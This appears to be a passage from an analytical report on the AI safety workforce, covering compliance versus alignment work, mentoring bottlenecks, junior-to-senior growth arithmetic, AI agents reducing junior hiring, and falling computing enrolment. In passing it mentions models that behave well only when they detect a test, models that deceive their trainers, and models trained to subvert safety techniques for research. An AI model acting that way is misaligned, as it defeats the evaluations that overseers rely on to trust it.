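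Reporting duties could plausibly favour testing for known dangers, because a pass rate is easy to put in a compliance file, while much alignment research is about dangers that nobody has observed yet. But Yu and colleagues trace the testing habit to computer science, where researchers have long compared systems on fixed tests, and they give no evidence that compliance caused it.

Silva does think "safety" has become too narrow, but the concern is that it neglects harms to society. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva adds that frontier companies' safety frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. Loss of control is a central concern of alignment research.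 If laws enforce these frameworks, the narrower meaning of safety could protect alignment research and leave less room for responsible AI.

Word counts are a poor way to track changes in a company's work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found some form of the word "ethic" in 31 of 180 OpenAI research publications, or 17.2%, but in only 3.8% of articles on the company's website. OpenAI evidently uses different vocabulary for different readers, so a word could disappear from its public announcements while the work continued.

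### How compliance could help alignment research

Most compliance work can't take people away from alignment research, because the people who do it come from other professions. A privacy lawyer who takes on AI governance was probably never going to study whether language models deceive their trainers. Supermarkets and banks have no alignment research to displace. Displacement is plausible mainly at frontier AI companies, where evaluations engineers and safety managers serve both compliance and alignment research.

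Laws may also give those companies a reason to pay for research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assessed whether each type of research would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. For example, rules that require a company to explain an AI system's decisions could lead it to pay for interpretability methods that also help to prevent accidents.

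But the same incentives could favour some research over the rest. Improving how models learn from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, accounted for 39% of the papers. Interpretability made up 24% and safety evaluations 11%. Only one paper was about "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies. None was about how several AI systems might safely interact. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on either subject, and thought governments or charities might need to fund both.

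That was partly too pessimistic, or at least is now out of date. Anthropic's project of training models to subvert its safety techniques is close to the neglected work on model organisms. The general concern still makes sense. A company can get legal credit for testing whether a model is dangerous, but may get none for an experiment that might help with a model five years from now. Regulation could then increase the total amount of safety research but reduce alignment's share of it, perhaps without reducing the amount of alignment research.

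Legal duties can also help safety staff in arguments with product managers, and responsible AI practitioners already cite laws for this purpose. If a company's published framework promises a test, an engineer who wants another week of testing can point to that promise instead of relying on the company's goodwill.

This helps people who run tests more directly than people who study alignment. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, the company may be able to comply by adding a classifier, without finding out why training failed to make the model refuse. Alignment researchers have a stronger case when a test reveals a problem that no filter can fix, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a finding could create new demand for their work.

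### Following the people and the money

None of these studies tracks whether staff or budgets moved from alignment research to compliance. The headcounts combine different occupations, and the papers record people's publications without recording which work they stopped doing.

Most of the staff moves that companies have made public were to areas other than compliance. OpenAI and Meta, for example, moved staff from closed teams to wider research and to products. The loss of AGI safety staff that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI would be a real drop in alignment work, but it came before SB 53 took effect and before the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied. Companies can prepare for a law in advance, but when Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained about products, not compliance.

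Public career profiles would allow a more direct test. A researcher could list everyone who held an alignment job at a frontier company in 2023 and record what they were doing three years later. If 200 people had such jobs and 40 had left them, 20 moves into compliance would be much stronger evidence of displacement than two. This method would miss anyone who kept the title of alignment researcher but spent two days a week on compliance reports, as well as alignment jobs that a company never created.

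Researchers could also compare companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. Suppose that after the laws take effect, alignment teams grow by 20% at companies above the threshold and by 40% at companies below it. That would suggest displacement, provided the teams had been growing at similar rates before. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one company's decision to close a team could produce the whole difference. The large companies also differ from the small ones in many other ways.

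The companies themselves could find out more easily. An evaluations team could record the hours it spends each year on regulators' files, and its manager could say how many of the team's posts the company approved because of the law. In the example of the six engineers, the answer depends entirely on whether the company hired the seventh.

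## How hiring shapes who enters the field and who advances

Companies can hire evaluations engineers only if someone has already trained them. People usually enter safety work as juniors, spend some years under supervision, and then either become independent enough to supervise others or leave. Each employer chooses only whom to hire this year, but together those choices affect how many people will be able to supervise others in five years.

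### Why employers turn down promising juniors

When MATS Research interviewed employers in late 2025, many talented juniors were trying to enter AI safety and too few senior people were free to teach them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, even when the organisation has money to hire. Employers therefore looked for people who needed very little supervision, most of whom were already senior.

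A non-profit with two senior researchers might have a grant that would pay for six juniors. Each junior would take up six hours of a senior's week, because a senior has to read their code, comment on their drafts and steer them away from experiments that can't work. Supervising three juniors would take each senior 18 hours a week, and the seniors also have to write papers and apply for the next grant. So the non-profit would hire one junior per senior and leave four posts empty. It would hire a stranger who needed only an hour of help a week, but it can't tell from an application form how much help someone will need, which is one reason employers rely on references.

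Some of those six hours don't require a great scientist. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, recommends project managers, people managers and executive coaches as research managers. If a research manager took over planning and career advice, and each junior then needed only three hours of a senior's time, the non-profit could hire twice as many juniors. But research managers are hard to find too, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves.

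At a few larger organisations in the MATS interviews, senior staff had time to supervise, but internal headcount limits prevented hiring.

MATS's own figures also complicate the idea that supervisors are scarce. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) reports that applications from would-be mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. Plenty of people are therefore willing to supervise, at least for 12 weeks when MATS provides the money and a research manager. The shortage must be of people whom MATS considers good enough, or who can take responsibility for an employee for years.

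Much of the evidence comes from MATS, directly or through Kidd. A spring 2026 review of published material on AI safety hiring also found that the field lacked senior researchers, but by its own account it relied heavily on MATS. BlueDot's conversations with employers offer somewhat more independent support.

### A hundred seniors and their juniors

The number of juniors each senior supervises affects how fast the senior group grows. Suppose the field has 100 seniors who each supervise three juniors, and training takes two years, so 150 juniors finish each year. If employers promote a third of them, or 50, and ten of the original seniors leave, the senior group grows by 40% that year.

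If each senior supervises only one junior, 50 juniors finish each year and about 17 become seniors. Ten seniors still leave, so the number of seniors grows by only about 7%. In general, the yearly growth rate is *jp*/*t* − *d*, where *j* is the number of juniors per senior, *p* is the share of juniors who are promoted, *t* is the years of training and *d* is the share of seniors who leave each year.

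Over five years, growth of 40% a year would turn 100 seniors into about 540, while 7% would produce about 140. The 540 figure is too high because juniors who start under a newly promoted senior need two years before they can become seniors, but the gap would still be large.

Taking on more juniors doesn't help if they learn too little. If having three juniors per senior made supervision so poor that only a tenth of the juniors earned promotion, the senior group would grow by just 5% a year, less than with one junior each. So the employers who told MATS they limit their intake may be right. Nobody has published a measure of how quickly supervision worsens as the number of juniors rises, so it is hard to say whether these employers are too cautious.

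Refusing juniors can also make sense for an employer but hurt the field. A small non-profit might train someone for two years and then lose them to a frontier AI company that offers twice the salary. The field would still have gained a senior, but the non-profit would have paid for the training and would have to start again. If every employer waits for others to train juniors, they will all end up competing for the same few seniors.

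Departures matter more when growth is slow. If 15% of seniors left each year instead of 10%, growth would fall from 40% to 35% with three juniors per senior, but from about 7% to 2% with one. The actual departure rate is unknown. The resignations and firings at OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because the people were prominent, so they are a poor guide to how many others leave.

Some people trained or recruited for safety go on to make models more capable. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2018 to 2020. The participant the commenter most clearly influenced had little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job improving OpenAI's models. This is one anecdote, but it shows why counting newcomers can exaggerate the growth of safety work.

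### Experienced people who try to get in

Hiring seniors from other fields avoids the two-year wait. If the 100 seniors in the example each supervised one junior and employers also hired ten experienced outsiders a year, the senior group would grow by about 17% instead of 7%.

People with this sort of experience are applying. The 18 career changers interviewed in 2026 came from fields such as law, government and technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Seven reached a point where they could no longer justify the effort. Five had started building their own projects or organisations, and three more were considering it.

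We can't use the seven in 18 figure to estimate how many career changers give up, because the group was probably more dissatisfied than most and the interviewers didn't separate people who had found safety jobs from those still looking. Even so, *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* also describes skilled people who want to work but can't find a role, and it blames the job market rather than the candidates.

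Employers may also misjudge outsiders' experience. Someone with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, heard from several people in AI safety that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound. Yet public health workers often have to act on a new disease before anyone has good data, and much AI safety work also requires acting without good data.

Whether outsiders could relieve the shortage depends on how quickly they learn the subject. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Employers disagree about what background research managers need. Some think a good project manager would struggle without research experience, while others think experience managing people matters more because it takes much longer to acquire. Employers could partly settle this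 by hiring a few managers of each kind and asking their teams a year later how much the managers had helped.

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, argues that funders should seek out established scientists rather than wait for them to apply. Its example comes from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed a way to analyse opponents who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers now use it to study how countries or companies might check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The essay found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to continue. A funder may have asked privately, and the two researchers may have been busy.

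A professor who switches to AI safety may bring a whole research group, including people who already know how to supervise, which is an advantage over hiring outsiders one at a time. But the professor must also learn which problems matter for AI, and may direct students towards the wrong ones in the meantime.

### What training supplies and what employers lack

Training programmes mostly produce researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, while roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work, such as journalism, policy and founding organisations, trained around 300. Nearly nine in ten places were therefore for research, but only 43% of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board had the research label.

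People who run talent programmes say that this leaves employers short of managers and operations staff. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager may attract hundreds of applicants, no more than five of whom meet the basic requirements. Some of them were recruiting for a new programme to train such generalists, so they had an interest in describing a shortage. Security also has few dedicated programmes, though AI companies seek security skills in almost half of their postings on the board.

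Fellowships should produce a larger share of researchers than employers advertise for, because people in other roles can train outside the field. A bank will train a security engineer and a charity will train a finance director, and both can later move to an AI safety organisation, but no bank trains people to study whether language models deceive their developers. How much larger the share should be depends on how willing employers are to hire people trained elsewhere.

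Hiring requirements may create part of the shortage. Employers often expect a programme manager to be committed to reducing AI risk and to know the field well. Suppose 300 people apply and 40 have managed large programmes, but only four of those know the field. The employer has four suitable candidates if it requires that knowledge, and 40 if it accepts people who still need to learn it. Someone who does similar work at a think tank argued that a good manager can learn a new subject in two or three weeks. An advocate for more generalists replied that it can take months, because a manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week and will get them wrong without that knowledge.

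A shortage of grantmakers can also hold up funding. The 2026 review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and sometimes leave good projects unfunded for lack of time. 80,000 Hours says the field also lacks executives, and that someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could be valuable even without much direct experience of AI.

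Kidd blames status for part of the problem. In AI safety, researchers tend to get more prestige and pay than people who start or run organisations, so someone who would make a good founder has a reason to become a mediocre researcher instead. Kidd helps run an AI safety organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that junior people should mostly not start organisations, because founders have to make hard research decisions without a mentor or much clear feedback. If that is right, founders mostly have to come from the small group of senior people who can also supervise junior staff. A senior researcher who leaves a team to start an organisation may create ten jobs, but there is then one fewer person to supervise the new hires.

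The scarcest people are arguably Connectors, who set new research agendas. Few employers look for them, but MATS Research suggests that training them may help the field more than training more people to work on existing agendas. Someone who finds a promising new problem can give a dozen others useful work, while another person on a crowded problem may add little.

This view leads to different training. More research managers would let the field take on more juniors, but wouldn't give it better problems to work on. A programme for agenda-setters would probably accept fewer people and let them fail for longer. It would also be riskier, because MATS didn't formally check how well its 2024 account of employers' needs had held up before publishing the new one. If the expected jobs for Connectors never appear, graduates will have trained for work that only a university or an unusually patient funder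 will pay for.

### What AI agents do to junior jobs

The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect that, within two to five years, they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work that somebody else has planned, and will place more value on judgement in choosing experiments and checking AI agents' work. Juniors used to develop this judgement by doing the technical work. Seniors also now have to divide their time between checking juniors' work and checking agents' work.

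Anthropic's *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (October 2026), quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), provides the most direct evidence on junior hiring from a company that employs many safety researchers. It reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and adverts for juniors became particularly scarce after December 2025.

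The company tripled in size, so it may employ more juniors than before even though their share of technical staff fell. If its technical staff also tripled, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. But with juniors at 9% of hires, the company would have to hire three times as many technical people overall to hire as many juniors as before. The figures cover all technical departments, so safety teams may have changed more or less than the average.

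Researchers disagree about whether AI is responsible for young people's difficulties in the wider economy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment, and other research suggesting that junior workers are losing out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that adverts for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) points out that conditions for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

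A general hiring slowdown can look like a decision to replace juniors. Suppose a software company employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and 100 older ones. It stops all hiring for two years, and nobody leaves. By then 20 of the young developers have turned 26 or 27, so the company has half as many young developers and 20% more older ones, although it never considered whether AI could do a junior's job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies can shrink a group of young workers without any increase in departures.

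A general hiring slowdown can't explain Anthropic's figures, because the company was hiring quickly and the junior share of its new hires still fell. The recent recovery in software hiring also seems to favour experience. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related jobs, and a 20% fall in young developers' employment. The first figure measures job adverts and the second measures employment, so they don't show that employers replaced juniors with seniors, but together they make a slowdown less convincing as the whole explanation.

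Managers may still want juniors for harder work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for more complex tasks. Their answers were hypothetical, and they may choose differently when they have a budget to meet. The tasks they consider too complex for AI will also change as models improve.

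### Where the next seniors might come from

If employers stop hiring juniors because agents can do junior work, each employer may save money while the field loses its future supervisors. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) describes a related "supervision paradox" in which companies need experienced engineers to oversee AI systems, but juniors who rely on AI tools may never gain that experience.

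Agents could instead help juniors learn faster. A junior who used to spend three weeks coding one experiment might now run five in the same time, and so get five chances to choose a question and find out whether it was a good one. This would help if juniors develop judgement mainly by making such choices. But if they develop it by spending two days debugging their own code, agents could remove the most useful part of the job.

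The table applies these possibilities to the same 100 seniors, starting from one junior each.

| What changes | New seniors a year | Seniors who leave | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 10 | 7% |
| Juniors learn in one year instead of two | 33 | 10 | 23% |
| Half as many juniors learn enough for promotion | 8 | 10 | −2% |
| Employers hire one junior for every two seniors | 8 | 10 | −2% |
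| Employers also hire ten experienced outsiders | 27 | 10 | 17% |

An employer could check whether its juniors are getting better at spotting mistakes in agents' work. Every few months it could give them an agent's report containing a deliberate mistake, such as a test whose answers the model had already seen, and count how many notice. If juniors who do most of their work through agents improve more slowly than the others, the employer could ask them to do some experiments by hand.

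Senior staff may also become less necessary if AI agents eventually learn to supervise research as well as carry it out. 80,000 Hours expects the reverse for now. It thinks that as people delegate more work to AI, organisations will depend more on experienced managers who can check the results and coordinate teams of people and agents. Someone also has to judge whether the agents are trustworthy, and a safety organisation would be unwise to leave that entirely to the agents.

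### From hiring to study and research

Students already seem to be responding to the job market. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that US enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges compared with autumn 2025. Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 10.4%. The final figures are due in January.

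The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links this year's enrolment changes to costs, new limits on federal loans for graduate students and uncertainty about AI's effect on technology jobs. Costs and loan limits can't explain much of the drop in undergraduate computing enrolment, because total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. Students evidently lost interest in computing in particular, most likely because they feared not finding a junior job, but the data don't record why anyone chose a subject.

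The effect on AI safety will probably be slow and small at first. Someone who decided against a four-year computing degree this autumn would have graduated in 2030. Fellowships also turn away most of their applicants. If 12% fewer people had applied to MATS in summer 2026, it would still have had about 1,940 applicants for 126 offers. Which students are lost matters more than how many. Losing people who only wanted a high salary might do little harm, but the strongest students have the most alternatives.

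Hiring can also influence research through training programmes. Frontier AI companies have the most money and mainly want people who can run experiments, so programmes that want to place their graduates have a reason to choose mentors who do experimental work. Kidd says MATS has increasingly moved from theoretical to experimental mentors and research, and mostly places people who run experiments. The share of fellows with a strong talent for new ideas seems to have fallen, though Kidd thinks their number has grown because MATS now takes more people.

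Critics think this has made the research worse. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that MATS had dropped almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easier, useless ones. Kidd replied that the complaint referred to two mentors, both of whom did important work. He said the decision had drawn on expert advice and feedback from earlier fellows. The critic later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across, and said their deeper disagreement was with most of the field. A former fellow who attended two cohorts found fewer very weak people in the later one, but also fewer deeply impressive ones.

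A change of topic is not necessarily a loss. Researchers can now study deception in real language models, and a theorist from 2016 might have chosen experiments too if such models had existed then. Jobs and better models both draw research toward experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from hiring.

| Link | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| A lack of supervisors makes employers refuse juniors | Interviews by MATS Research and BlueDot | Employers report it, but nobody has counted the refusals |
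| AI agents reduce junior hiring | Anthropic's hiring figures; conflicting national studies | The junior share clearly fell at one company; the cause is likely but unproven |
| Fewer junior jobs put students off computing | National Student Clearinghouse Research Center | The fall in enrolment is measured; the reason is conjecture |
| Demand for experimenters changes training | Kidd on MATS's mentors | The change is documented; hiring is a plausible cause |
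| Changes in training alter which research gets done | Disputed accounts from MATS and its critics | Mostly conjecture |
| Fewer juniors now means fewer seniors later | Arithmetic with invented numbers | Conjecture, and dependent on how people learn with agents |

MATS could use its records of the mentors it turned down, and what they wanted to study, to test whether its choice of mentors affects which research gets done. If most of them found other assistants and published the work anyway, the choice changed little beyond who got the training. But if most dropped the subject, the selection committee has helped decide which questions about AI get studied by choosing who fills a few places.
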